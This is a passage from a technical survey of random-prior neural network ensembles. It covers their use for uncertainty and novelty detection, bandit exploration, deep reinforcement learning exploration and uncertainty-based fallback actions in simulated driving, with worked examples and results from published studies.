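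The two-weight regression model shows how this can happen. All nine observations were at (1, 0), where the exact posterior variance is 0.1. The input (0.1, 0.1) lies in a direction absent from the training data, yet its posterior variance is 0.1² × 0.1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.011, about a ninth of the variance at the familiar input. The inference is correct, and the variance is small because the model assumes that outputs are small when inputs are small.

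The same assumption is built into ReLU networks without bias terms. Multiplying every pixel value by 0.1 multiplies every output by 0.1, so the variance across members falls to a hundredth. The copying error falls by the same factor, since the outputs of both the frozen network and its copy shrink. Both measures are therefore lower for a very dim image, even though it may be quite unlike the training data. The entropy of a classifier's prediction would rise instead. If one of ten classes leads each of the others by 10 logits, dimming cuts the lead to 1, and the top probability falls from 99.96% to 23%.

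In one of Quint's experiments on simulated robots, uncertainty tracked errors but not unfamiliarity. A seed ensemble learned from expert behaviour to predict a humanoid robot's movements and was then tested on random actions. Its AUROC was 0.285, so it was usually less uncertain about the unfamiliar data. But within the unfamiliar data, its variance had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the squared error. The variance included estimated noise as well as disagreement, so this is not a pure test of epistemic uncertainty. Still, the ensemble would have been useful for deciding which predictions to trust, though not for detecting unfamiliar behaviour.

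Users of random priors can reply that D'Angelo and Henning's result counts against particular priors, and that they can choose another. A random Fourier prior has the same variance at every input before training, so dimming an image doesn't reduce that variance. Switching from ReLU to Fourier priors improved gap detection on most of Diaz-Bone and colleagues' regression datasets. Images are harder, because distance between pixel values is a poor guide to what an image contains. Shifting a picture of a striped shirt by a few pixels can change most of the pixel values without changing what the picture shows. A useful prior for photographs would probably have to work on features, which may not preserve the signs that an image is unfamiliar.

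D'Angelo and Henning also argue that a prior good for detection may be bad for classification, since a classifier has to generalise to new images while a detector has to treat some of them as unfamiliar. Copying networks avoid this conflict because they are separate from the classifier, so their prior does not affect its accuracy. But their score does not measure uncertainty about the label. If a hospital buys a new scanner whose images look different but are just as easy to classify, a good copying network will flag all of them, even though a good classifier ensemble would flag none.

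## Bandit comparisons

In a bandit problem, an agent's choices determine which data it gets, so poor uncertainty estimates can stop it from discovering its own mistakes. A contextual bandit runs in rounds. In each round, the agent sees a context, such as a customer's browsing history, and chooses one of several actions, such as an advertisement to show. It receives a reward for that action and doesn't find out what the others would have paid. Regret is the expected reward that the agent loses by not always choosing the best action:

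R(T) = Σₜ [r(xₜ, a*ₜ) − r(xₜ, aₜ)]

Here r(x, a) is the expected reward of action a in context x, aₜ is the agent's choice in round t, and a*ₜ is the best choice. Regret stops growing once the agent always chooses the best action. If the agent keeps choosing a worse action, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

### Giving up on a good action

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.5, while action B gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The agent knows A's reward and tries B once. If B gives 0, every member of a collapsed ensemble predicts 0 for B. Thompson sampling draws a member at random, but every member predicts a higher reward for A, so the agent chooses A and learns nothing more about B. It never tries B again and earns on average 0.3 less per round than if it always chose B, or about 300 less over 1,000 rounds.

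If the members always predict B's average reward so far, and ties go to B, the agent eventually abandons B in 25% of runs.

Suppose the ensemble has five members, with anchors for B at −0.7, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6, and a ridge penalty of 1. After n trials of B with total reward S, a member with anchor a predicts (S + a)/(n + 1).

| Rewards from B so far | Members' predictions for B | Members that prefer B |
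|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.35, 0.05, 0.20, 0.45, 0.80 | 1 of 5 |
| 0, 1 | 0.10, 0.37, 0.47, 0.63, 0.87 | 2 of 5 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.53, 0.60, 0.73, 0.90 | 4 of 5 |

After the first reward of 0, the agent still tries B in one round out of five, and the later rewards lead most of the other ensemble members to favor B. The agent abandons B for good only if the zeros outnumber the ones by three at some point, which happens in 1.6% of runs.

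This persistence adds little regret when B is bad. If B gave a reward of 1 only 20% of the time, the agent would try it about five times before stopping, for a total regret of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the collapsed ensemble.

### The Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown

Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, tested more than 50 configurations of Thompson sampling and simpler strategies. They turned eight real datasets into bandit problems. In the mushroom task, the reward is 5 for eating a safe mushroom, 5 or −35 with equal probability for eating a poisonous one, and 0 for declining. In several others, the agent receives a reward of 1 for choosing the correct class.

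The methods included Bayesian linear regression, Gaussian processes, dropout, variational inference (which fits a simple distribution to the posterior) and bootstrapped networks. The default bootstrapped agent had ten networks, each trained on every observation, so it was in effect a seed ensemble.

The table compares it with three other agents in their default settings. The greedy agent uses one network and always takes the action with the highest prediction. "Neural linear" fits an exact Bayesian linear regression to the outputs of a network's last hidden layer, and "linear" fits one directly to the context. The table reports regret as a percentage of what choosing at random would incur, averaged over 50 runs.

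| Task | Greedy network | Seed ensemble, 10 networks | Neural linear | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 6.68 | 5.60 | 2.22 | 2.37 |
| Statlog | 2.85 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 7.34 |
| Covertype | 27.74 | 26.23 | 29.91 | 34.00 |
| Financial | 12.73 | 9.21 | 11.44 | 5.66 |
| Jester | 69.93 | 73.38 | 75.43 | 61.87 |
| Adult | 83.09 | 82.66 | 87.31 | 76.80 |
| Song | 91.55 | 90.60 | 95.18 | 86.14 |
| Census | 38.58 | 38.86 | 55.34 | 32.56 |
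| Wheel, δ = 0.5 | 25.10 | 5.87 | 1.10 | 1.63 |
| Wheel, δ = 0.7 | 44.89 | 28.47 | 1.77 | 2.11 |
| Wheel, δ = 0.9 | 89.85 | 90.62 | 4.32 | 5.28 |
| Wheel, δ = 0.95 | 104.72 | 102.59 | 11.42 | 10.65 |
| Wheel, δ = 0.99 | 104.23 | 101.76 | 52.64 | 57.86 |
| **Mean rank** | **28.7** | **22.4** | **22.0** | **13.9** |

The linear agent had the best mean rank of all the configurations. The seed ensemble and neural linear had almost the same mean rank, but the ensemble had lower regret on seven of the eight real datasets, while neural linear did far better on the wheel, an artificial problem that requires exploration.

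Some of the real datasets need little exploration. Riquelme and colleagues found that the randomness of ordinary training often provided enough. When they tuned the bootstrapped agent on two of the datasets, the best version had only two networks on one and three on the other.

In the wheel problem, contexts are random points in a disc of radius 1. Action 1 always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four actions give about 1.0 when the context is within radius δ. Beyond that radius, one of the four gives about 50 instead, and which one depends on the quadrant. A larger δ makes these high rewards rarer. At δ = 0.95, only about 10% of contexts lie beyond the radius.

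Every agent began by trying each action three times. At δ = 0.95, there is about a 74% chance that none of these trials yields a reward of 50. In that case, all the rewards are close to 1.0 or 1.2, and nothing in the data trains the networks to predict higher values. This resembles the left side of the eleven-point regression example, where every target was 0.

An agent that always chose action 1 would have a normalised regret of about 120 at δ = 0.95 and 104 at δ = 0.99, slightly worse than choosing at random. The seed ensemble scored 103 and 102, so it probably got stuck on action 1 in most runs. Riquelme and colleagues suggest this happened because the networks mostly agreed.

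Actual resampling may have helped a little. A tuned version with two networks, each trained on a random 95% of observations, reduced regret at δ = 0.95 to 63. But a greedy network tuned on the same dataset had a regret of 74, so other settings may account for much of the improvement.

The study came out before the 2018 paper on random prior functions, and none of its ensembles had an additive or anchored prior. It shows that a seed ensemble can fail when a bandit requires exploration, but it doesn't show whether a random prior would have prevented the failure.

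The two linear methods may indicate how a random-prior ensemble would perform, since both place an explicit prior on the weights of a linear model. Lemma 3 implies that training with random anchors and target noise would produce similar draws if the noise variance were known. However, Bayes by Backprop, a variational method that also has an explicit prior, scored 102 at δ = 0.95. Riquelme and colleagues found that this method performed worse when training stopped before convergence. The linear methods avoid this problem because they calculate their posteriors exactly. A random-prior ensemble of neural networks also depends on gradient training, so it might not match the linear methods either.

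### A linear bandit with and without priors

The 2022 study by Dwaracherla and colleagues includes a direct comparison on a small linear bandit. Each of the four actions is a random two-dimensional vector x with expected reward θ·x, where the unknown θ is drawn from a normal prior. The noise variance is c₁x₁² + c₂x₂², with c₁ and c₂ drawn between 0 and 1, so some actions are noisier than others.

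The ensemble without priors had far higher regret than the ensemble with priors, and adding bootstrapping reduced regret further. The bootstrapping added random noise to the rewards instead of resampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues show these results as curves and give no numerical values.

The bandit experiments simulated infinitely large ensembles by solving the training problem again in every round with new random draws. A small ensemble would perform worse because it reuses the same few members.

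The design almost guarantees a poor result without priors. The members of a linear ensemble without priors are identical, so Thompson sampling becomes greedy choice. This makes the experiment an easier test for priors than a comparison with neural networks trained from different random seeds, because those networks can still disagree.

With the settings that Dwaracherla and colleagues used, the ensemble with priors and bootstrapping is equivalent to exact Thompson sampling. Without bootstrapping, the ensemble lacks target noise. Wider anchors can't fully replace that noise, because no fixed width is right throughout a bandit run.

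The ensembles without bootstrapping were also tuned for the lowest final regret. A real agent could not do this, because it would have to finish the task before choosing its settings.

### Neural bandits

Random priors were used in neural bandits before the 2018 paper. *Ensemble Sampling* (Lu and Van Roy, 2017) used anchored ensembles with target noise for Thompson sampling. The method, also called ensemble sampling, starts each network at its anchor.

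In one test, a single ReLU unit with 100 inputs determined the expected rewards of 100 actions. Ensemble sampling with ten networks had lower regret than the best-tuned ε-greedy agent, which usually takes the action that looks best but sometimes picks one at random. With 50 networks, regret was lower by orders of magnitude. Ensemble sampling also beat ε-greedy and dropout when a network with 50 hidden units generated the rewards.

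Lu and Van Roy did not include an ensemble without anchors, so the gains could have come from the anchors, the target noise or the use of several networks. They also drew the anchors from the same distribution as the true weights, a distribution that a real agent would not know.

Dwaracherla, Lu and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test with neural networks in *Hypermodels for Exploration*. They generated rewards with a random network of two hidden layers with three units each, and added noise of variance 1. The actions were random vectors with 20 entries. Ensembles with additive priors had significantly lower regret than ensembles without them, across different numbers of actions and ensemble sizes. The paper plots this comparison but gives no numerical values.

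The priors had two advantages. They had the same architecture as the network that generated the rewards, and the trainable networks started with very small weights (standard deviation about 0.05). If the ensemble without priors started the same way, its members' initial predictions would differ by only about 0.05, mostly by a constant that doesn't affect the choice of action. By comparison, the outputs of random reward networks at any given action have a standard deviation of about 2.5.

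A seed ensemble with larger starting weights might therefore have explored better. But according to *Hypermodels for Exploration*, gradient descent tends to become too slow when the starting weights are large enough to represent broad prior uncertainty. An additive prior provides large initial differences between ensemble members while the trainable weights stay small.

In the main experiment, where every ensemble had priors, adding noise to the rewards increased regret. This is the opposite of the linear result, but differences between the experiments could explain this. The neural bandit had the same noise variance for every action, and Dwaracherla and colleagues argue that bootstrapping adds little in that case if the priors are well tuned. Noisy targets may also be harder for a neural network to fit, whereas the linear experiment used exact solutions.

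### Evidence from joint predictions

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* extends the choice between a fair coin and a fixed one to a bandit with many fair coins and one fixed coin. The regret of an agent that relies on marginal predictions grows in proportion to the number of actions, whereas exact Thompson sampling keeps regret below a constant that doesn't depend on that number.

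In the paper's experiments on bandits generated by random networks, methods with better joint predictions tended to make better decisions. Random priors improved joint predictions on the same kind of generated problem, which is indirect evidence that they help in bandits too. An epinet, which has a built-in prior, outperformed large ensembles with a small fraction of the computation. The epinet's prior networks came from the same distribution as the networks that generated the data, and its architecture differs from an ensemble's, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the prior.

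The lower compute requirement matters in practice. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) used Thompson sampling to recommend new content and left ensembles out of its experiments because the compute they need grows with the number of members.

### How many members an agent needs

A small ensemble can stop exploring too early even with random priors. The five-member example stops choosing B after three rewards of zero in a row because none of its anchors is high enough for a member to still rank B first. A larger ensemble is more likely to include a member with a high enough anchor, though each member is then sampled less often.

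*An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022) proves a regret bound for linear bandits when the ensemble members start from prior draws and train on perturbed rewards. The part of the bound caused by imperfect posterior samples shrinks as the ensemble grows. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) shows that, with d features and T rounds, an ensemble of order d log T is enough for regret of order (d log T)^(5/2) √T. With 20 features and 10,000 rounds, d log T is about 184, but the required ensemble size also depends on a constant factor.

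*Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026) improves the regret bound to order d^(3/2) √T, up to logarithmic factors, for the same ensemble size. This matches the known guarantee for Thompson sampling.

These theorems do not extend to neural networks, where adding members may not be enough. In the neural bandit of *Hypermodels for Exploration*, ensembles with priors did about as well as a linear hypermodel when there were 200 actions. With more actions, the ensembles did much worse than the hypermodel, and increasing their size from 10 to 300 networks did not close the gap. Dwaracherla, Lu and colleagues suspect the cause was unreliable training of the individual networks.

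## Exploration in reinforcement learning

In a bandit problem, each choice brings an immediate reward, but in many tasks a reward depends on a long series of choices. A reinforcement learning agent acts in episodes, such as single games or journeys. At each step it observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. Many agents learn Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward from taking action a in state s through the end of the episode. A discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

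Collapse does more harm when rewards are delayed. The collapsed bandit agent gave up on a good action after one unlucky trial, when a few more trials would have corrected it. An agent that has to make twenty correct moves before its first reward gets no rewards along the way that could correct it. If all its rewards so far are 0, every ensemble member can predict 0 everywhere, and bootstrapping doesn't help, as in the eleven-point example. No member then values an unexplored state above a familiar one. If exploring also carries a small penalty, every member learns to avoid it.

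An agent that explores by choosing actions at random is unlikely to complete a long sequence of correct moves. With two possible actions at each step, its chance of making twenty correct moves in a row is about one in a million, and each additional step halves it. Osband and colleagues raised this problem in 2016 when they introduced bootstrapped DQN. Their alternative, deep exploration, means deliberately heading for an informative state, even if it is many steps away.

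### Bootstrapped DQN with a prior

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns to predict Q-values from stored experience. Bootstrapped DQN trains an ensemble of them. In the 2018 version, Osband and colleagues add a frozen random network to each member:

1. Create K trainable networks fₖ, each with its own frozen network pₖ. Member k's value is Qₖ = fₖ + βpₖ.
2. At the start of an episode, pick one member at random. Follow it until the episode ends, always taking the action to which it gives the highest value.
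3. Store each transition (s, a, r, s′) in each member's memory with a probability of 50%. This is the bootstrapping.
4. Train each fₖ on transitions from its own memory, then return to step 2.

The training loss compares two predictions that are one step apart, which is why it is known as a temporal-difference loss:

Lₖ = Σ [r + γ maxₐ′ (f̄ₖ + βpₖ)(s′, a′) − (fₖ + βpₖ)(s, a)]²

Here f̄ₖ is an older copy of fₖ, used so that the target does not change at every update. The same frozen prior appears in both the target and the prediction.

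Suppose that each move right gives a reward of −0.001, that moving left has a value of 0, and that γ is 1. The agent has visited the first two cells on the way right but never the third. One member's estimate for the best action in the third cell happens to be 0.4. Its target for moving right is then 0.4 − 0.001 = 0.399 from the second cell and 0.398 from the first, so an agent following this member crosses the two familiar cells to reach the unfamiliar one. A collapsed member's estimate for the third cell is 0, which makes the value of moving right −0.001 from either of the first two cells, so an agent following it goes left.

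If the third cell is empty, training cancels the prior there, but some member may still assign a high value to the fourth. Osband and colleagues stress that the prior doesn't have to describe a good route to the reward, which a random network is extremely unlikely to do. Some member only has to overestimate the value of each newly reached state. The maximum in the target makes this common. If a member's values for two actions in an unseen state are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the larger is positive three times out of four.

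Following one member for the whole episode matters because a new member at every step might turn the agent around halfway. Each member also has to learn from its own target. Osband and colleagues show what goes wrong in a common alternative, which fits a single normal distribution to each value. Suppose one state leads, without reward, to another whose value has mean m and variance v. If the agent fits an independent distribution with mean μ and variance σ² to the first state by minimising the expected squared difference, the loss is

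(μ − m)² + σ² + v

which is lowest at σ = 0. The agent becomes certain of the first state's value, although that value depends entirely on the uncertain second one. In the ensemble, a member that expects 0.4 in the second state also expects 0.4 in the first, and one that expects −0.2 expects −0.2 in both, so the disagreement travels backwards intact.

### Chains of up to 60 steps

Osband and colleagues' main test is an N-by-N grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and falls one row per step, moving left or right. A fixed random rule determines which of the two actions moves the agent right in each cell, so repeating one action doesn't work. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N. The agent receives the only reward, worth 1, only if it moves right at every step, for a total of 0.99. Every other policy gets a total of zero or less.

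An agent that moves at random finds the reward about once in 2ᴺ episodes. Osband and colleagues allowed up to 500,000 episodes, enough for such an agent to find the reward only when N is about 19 or less. At N = 60, the agent would need about 10¹⁸ episodes.

The experiments covered values of N from 5 to 60, with ensembles of 20 small networks and five random seeds. One version used only the bootstrap, another also pulled each member's weights back toward their random starting values, and a third had an additive prior. All three learned much faster than ε-greedy, but only the version with the additive prior scaled to long chains. Its learning time grew roughly as N³, consistent with the theory for problems small enough that the agent can store each state's value separately.

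In a further test with a limit of 50,000 episodes, Osband and colleagues varied the strength of anchoring, which pulls the weights towards their starting values, and found little or no benefit at any setting. Larger ensembles solved longer chains, though the gains soon levelled off.

An agent counted as having learned the task once its average regret per episode fell below 0.9, a lenient threshold. An agent that never finds the reward has a regret of about 0.99, so succeeding in roughly one episode in eleven is enough. The results therefore measure how long each agent took to discover the reward and start returning to it, but not how reliably it did so later.

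The experiment is a clean comparison of the additive prior with the bootstrap alone. The networks were the same size, and Osband and colleagues tuned both the prior scale and the anchoring strength by grid search. The comparison with anchoring is less clean because the anchors were also the starting weights. The experiment did not include a plain seed ensemble.

The chain also suits random priors unusually well. The network receives each cell as a separate input that is 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise, so no cell resembles another. Diaz-Bone and colleagues observe that almost any random prior gives a useful novelty signal with this encoding. Training the trainable network to cancel the prior in visited cells does little to cancel it in the others. In the regression experiments, by contrast, nearly straight ReLU priors disappeared in the gaps between clusters of data. The encoding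 may also explain why the bootstrap alone did better than ε-greedy, since the first-layer weights for an unvisited cell keep their random starting values.

The chain tests whether an agent can use its uncertainty about a distant state to make a plan. Dropout and learned noise on the weights, two other ways of adding randomness, did not scale to large grids even after tuning. Neither did an agent with a bonus for rarely visited states, although Osband and colleagues gave it the true visit counts.

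### Cartpole and Montezuma's Revenge

A table of values could solve the chain, so Osband and colleagues also used a task with continuous states. In their version of cartpole, a pole hangs from a cart, and the agent has to move the cart to swing the pole up. It receives a positive reward only while the pole is nearly upright, the cart is close to the centre, and both are moving slowly. Moving the cart reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that has never balanced the pole has seen only zero or negative rewards, so staying still looks best from its data.

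Only the ensemble with additive priors learned the task. A DQN with ε-greedy exploration, the bootstrapped ensemble without priors, and D4PG (then a leading algorithm for continuous control) never obtained any positive reward. Because the two ensembles differ only in the prior, this is the strongest evidence from the 2018 paper that an additive prior helps when states resemble each other. The test did not include an anchored ensemble. The state has few dimensions, and Osband and colleagues designed the penalties and rewards to require deep exploration, so the result provides little evidence about how often ordinary tasks need a prior.

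Osband and colleagues compared several prior scales with a strong DQN baseline on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which even a perfect player can go hundreds of steps without a reward. The agent saw only the pixels, and the ensemble members shared their convolutional layers to save computation. Osband and colleagues conclude that the prior can be critical to successful exploration in this game.

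This evidence is weaker than the cartpole result. Each curve averages only three seeds, and when rewards are this rare, one lucky run can change the average greatly. Comparing prior scales isolates the effect of the prior's strength, but the method also differs from the baseline in using an ensemble instead of a single network. Osband and colleagues add that their implementation differs from earlier ones, so their baseline scores are not directly comparable with published scores.

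### Tasks where priors made little difference

Anchoring gave no advantage on an easier version of cartpole. In *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks*, Pearce, Anastassacos and colleagues (2018) used the standard task, in which the pole starts upright and the agent earns 1 for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. They trained ten networks with a single hidden layer and averaged the results of five runs. Thompson sampling with the anchored ensemble earned about as much over 1,000 episodes as an ε-greedy network, though it learned more steadily. The ensemble did no worse without the anchors, and changing the number of networks had little effect.

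Pearce and colleagues suggest that anchoring mainly prevents overfitting, which may not matter in a task without noise. A simpler explanation is that their agent earned some reward from the first step, so its data never consisted only of zeros, and it could improve without a plan to reach a distant state. The agent also chose each action separately, according to the probability that it was the better one, instead of following one ensemble member for a whole episode. It would therefore have struggled with deep exploration even if the task had required it.

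The evidence from other Atari games is mixed. *Randomized Value Functions via Multiplicative Normalizing Flows* (2018) found no improvement from adding priors to bootstrapped DQN, according to Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2022) in *Improving the Diversity of Bootstrapped DQN by Replacing Priors with Noise*. They argue that fixed priors keep the ensemble members different only in rarely visited states, so the members become alike late in training.

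Meng and colleagues' method leaves out the prior and adds fresh random noise to the learning target at every update, scaled to the size of the Q-values. It scored higher than bootstrapped DQN without the noise on almost all of the ten games they compared in detail. But they did not train an agent with additive priors, so the experiment is not evidence that noise is better than a prior. The confidence intervals come from five evaluation episodes within a single training run, and a second run might have given different results.

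Disagreement under a good posterior should also shrink in familiar states, because an agent that has visited a state thousands of times has little left to learn there. If the ensemble members all agree on a poor strategy, the cause may be poor training or an unexplored alternative further away. Noise may help with poor training by moving the networks out of a bad solution. But fresh noise has a different effect from the noise in the linear theory, where each member keeps its own noisy copy of the targets, because fresh noise mostly averages out over many updates.

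Most Atari games also give rewards far more often than Montezuma's Revenge does. A prior that is essential in a game with almost no rewards could add nothing where rewards are more frequent, as in the two versions of cartpole.

### Mazes and a simulated cheetah

In the most recent test, Diaz-Bone and colleagues removed the rewards and measured coverage, the fraction of a task's states that an agent visits at least once. They divided continuous states into bins to count them. The tasks were DeepSea (a chain grid with N = 50), PointMaze (a spiral maze that the agent crosses as a moving point), and a simulated two-legged cheetah with 17 state variables and six joints to control.

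One of the agents closely follows the 2018 method. It has an ensemble with fixed ReLU priors, trains each member on bootstrapped data and follows one member per episode. But each member also has an actor, a second network that learns to choose actions, because finding the best of infinitely many movements is difficult. The actors and value networks learn by soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that on its own explores only through random variation in its actions.

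| Agent | DeepSea | PointMaze | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling with ReLU priors | little benefit | good coverage | little benefit |
| Random network distillation | better than SAC | failed | better than SAC |
| SOMBRL, which uses uncertainty about a learned model of the task | better than SAC | better than SAC | better than SAC |
| DEVOTE, the method of Diaz-Bone and colleagues | equal to the best baseline | best | best |

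The experiment doesn't include an ensemble without priors, so it tests how reliable random priors are across tasks, but not whether they improve on random seeds or bootstrapping. An ensemble without priors might have done even worse on all three tasks, or about the same.

The poor DeepSea result seems to contradict the 2018 paper, in which additive priors solved grids of this size. A difference in training time may explain part of the discrepancy. Diaz-Bone and colleagues allowed 500,000 steps, or 10,000 episodes of 50 steps. If learning takes about N³ episodes, a grid with N = 50 needs about 125,000 episodes, although the constant in that estimate is unknown. Some other agents did better in the same number of steps, so Thompson sampling was at least slower. The switch from DQN to actor-critic training could also have contributed.

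In two harder tasks with rewards, a simulated ant has to walk around a wall and a robot arm has to carry a cube to a target. The rewards for small improvements lead the ant straight to the wall and the arm only to lift the cube. DEVOTE earned the most reward on both tasks. Random network distillation was the only baseline that reached the goal on the ant task; Thompson sampling with priors did not.

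### When the prior enters the reward

Diaz-Bone and colleagues trace part of the problem to the temporal-difference loss. If g is the frozen prior, with its scale included, the trainable network f learns as if the reward were

r̃ = r + γg(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

Suppose the true reward is 0, γ is 0.998, and the prior is 0.7 at the current step and −0.4 at the next. The network then trains on a reward of −1.1. In a task with few rewards, it learns mostly from variation in the prior.

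In principle, this does no harm. Along an episode, the extra terms add up to

(γg₁ − g₀) + γ(γg₂ − g₁) + γ²(γg₃ − g₂) + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term that follows it, so only −g₀ remains if the episode is long. The correct f is therefore the true value minus the prior g, which makes f + g exactly right. An agent with a perfect memory for every state would reach that solution. But a neural network makes errors when it fits an irregular function, and temporal-difference learning copies the errors at one state into the targets for the states before it.

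To test the diagnosis, Diaz-Bone and colleagues froze a partly trained cartpole policy and trained only the networks that predict its value. They found the correct values by running the policy repeatedly, and measured a state's familiarity by how often the policy visited it. With the ordinary loss, the predicted uncertainty was almost the same in familiar and unfamiliar states, and the predicted values were somewhat too high. On the cheetah task, the predicted values were far too high when the prior varied rapidly.

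These tests used random Fourier priors, whereas the Thompson sampling agent had ReLU priors. ReLU priors tend to be smoother, so g changes less from one step to the next and adds less noise. The diagnosis is plausible for that agent, but these results don't show how much of its poor coverage came from this fault. Another possible cause is that the ReLU priors lost their disagreement in unvisited regions, as they did in the regression gaps.

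### Separating the reward from the prior

The remedy of Diaz-Bone and colleagues is to split the trainable network into three parts, each with its own loss:

Qₖ = b + hₖ + cₖ + gₖ

- The base network b is common to all members and learns the value of the real rewards by ordinary temporal-difference learning, without seeing the prior.
- The corrector cₖ learns to output −gₖ at the states and actions that the agent has visited. The remainder, cₖ + gₖ, is therefore near zero there and may stay large elsewhere.
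- The third network, hₖ, learns the discounted sum of the remainders at later steps. It carries uncertainty about distant states back to the current one.

If the remainder is zero in all visited states and 0.5 in an unvisited state two steps away, hₖ is about 0.5 at the current state, as in the three-cell example. But errors in fitting the prior no longer change the reward estimate. Diaz-Bone and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently flexible networks, any solution that minimises the three separate losses also minimises the ordinary loss for the same targets. The reverse doesn't hold, because the ordinary loss depends only on the sum of the parts, so errors in one part can cancel errors in another.

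In the cartpole test, the separated loss improved detection of unfamiliar states and made uncertainty match error more closely with every prior tested. In the cheetah test, it did so only when the prior was smooth enough. Predictions in the least familiar states were poor with either loss.

Besides changing the loss, DEVOTE uses random Fourier priors and replaces each remainder with its absolute value before adding it up. Otherwise, remainders of 0.5 and −0.5 on the same route would cancel, although both are signs of unexplored states. DEVOTE also averages the uncertainty over members and adds it to the estimated value as a bonus, so it is no longer a form of Thompson sampling. Finally, it mixes new random weights into the exploring networks at regular intervals, because each discovery moves the most interesting region and networks that have trained for a long time can become unable to adapt.

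Diaz-Bone and colleagues removed these components one at a time. Without the separated loss, coverage fell in all three tasks. The Fourier prior hardly mattered in DeepSea, where each cell has its own input, but it was important for the cheetah. In the spiral maze, the fresh weights mattered most. In a simpler U-shaped maze, agents without fresh weights explored the first corridor and then stalled, while more and more of their units stopped responding to any input.

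The ablations support the claim that prior-based exploration can fail for several independent reasons, some unrelated to the uncertainty estimate. But all the ablations start from DEVOTE, and nobody added the separated loss to the Thompson sampling agent, so it is unclear whether that change alone would have fixed the 2018 method.

### Driving agents that fall back on a safe action

An agent can also use disagreement after training, to recognise situations it isn't prepared for. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained an ensemble of ten networks with additive priors to drive a simulated truck on a one-way motorway. After training, the truck may take an action only if the standard deviation of the members' Q-values, divided by their mean, is below 0.02. If no action qualifies, the truck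 brakes hard.

All the cars in training drove at 15 to 35 metres per second. Hoel and colleagues placed a stationary vehicle 300 metres ahead of the truck. A single DQN braked too late and hit it. The ensemble's average prediction also favoured driving on, but its members' disagreement exceeded the threshold as soon as the vehicle came within sensor range, and the truck stopped in time. When a car approached from behind at 55 metres per second, the DQN changed lanes in front of it and crashed, while the ensemble waited for the car to pass. Oncoming vehicles raised the uncertainty to at least ten times the threshold.

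*Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) describes a car that gives way when it is uncertain. This prevented every collision in the ordinary test episodes and most collisions when traffic was faster than in training.

Disagreement between the ensemble members may not fully explain the result of that experiment. The agent earned 1 for crossing and −1 for a collision, so its mean Q-value falls towards zero as a collision becomes more likely. With a standard deviation of 0.04, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is about 0.04 when the mean is 0.9 but 0.4 when the mean is 0.1, above the experiment's threshold of 0.2. The rule could therefore trigger because the members' Q-values are all low in a dangerous situation, even if they differ little. A later study avoids this ambiguity by using the variance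 alone.

Both of these experiments compare the ensemble with a single network, so they can't show what the prior contributed. The later study, *Ensemble Quantile Networks* by Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), includes an ensemble without a prior. In it, a simulated truck must cross a busy road where buildings or other objects block its view. The table gives averages over five training runs, each with 1,000 test episodes in familiar traffic and no fallback.

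| Agent | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Single DQN | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Bootstrapped ensemble, no prior | 3.0% | 29.4 s |
| Bootstrapped ensemble with additive priors | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| Single network that predicts the whole distribution of returns | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Ensemble with additive priors that predicts the whole distribution | 0.9% | 32.0 s |

The prior halved the collision rate, but the truck took 29% longer to cross. Some of the gain may come from waiting for larger gaps in the traffic, and a single network without a prior was nearly as safe and took less time. Hoel and colleagues call the prior's effect in familiar traffic relatively small. The bootstrap alone was enough to learn the task, which fits the pattern in cartpole and Atari, since random driving soon produces both crossings and collisions.

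They also tested the ensemble with priors on crossing cars driving at up to 25 metres per second, when the fastest in training had driven at 15. Collisions rose sharply with speed when the agent had no fallback. A fallback with a strict limit on the variance reduced collisions almost to zero, but more episodes ran out of time because the truck did not cross. The collision rates in the table don't show whether the prior was necessary for this, since they come from traffic that all the agents had trained on.

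## How much depends on the scale and shape of the prior

A fixed variance limit like the truck's works only if the variances have a suitable size, which the prior scale β helps determine. Changing β may also change which inputs look most uncertain, depending on how much disagreement the seeds already produce.

### What β can change

After training, a member's prediction can differ from the ensemble average for two reasons. Some of the differences in starting weights and data order survive training, and so does the part of the frozen function that the trainable network failed to cancel. Call these leftovers sₖ(x) and, for β = 1, rₖ(x). If the fit responds linearly, doubling the frozen function doubles what remains of it, so the member's deviation is

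sₖ(x) + β rₖ(x)

The seeds and the priors are independent random draws, so their variances add:

v(x) = v_seed(x) + β² v_prior(x)

The formula is exact for linear regression with a fixed penalty and for infinitely wide networks trained on squared error, but approximate for ordinary networks.

Suppose a familiar input has v_seed = 0.04 and v_prior = 0.01, and an unfamiliar one has v_seed = 0.03 and v_prior = 0.5. An alarm goes off when the variance exceeds 0.2.

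| β | Variance, familiar input | Variance, unfamiliar input | Ranking | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0401 | 0.035 | wrong | silent for both |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.53 | right | unfamiliar input only |
| 10 | 1.04 | 50.03 | right | both |

The ranking is correct for every β above about 0.14, but the fixed-threshold alarm works only for β between about 0.58 and 4. As β grows, AUROC over many inputs moves from the value the seeds alone would give to the value the prior alone would give, then levels off. A study can therefore report that detection is insensitive to β even though a fixed threshold would fail over most of the same range.

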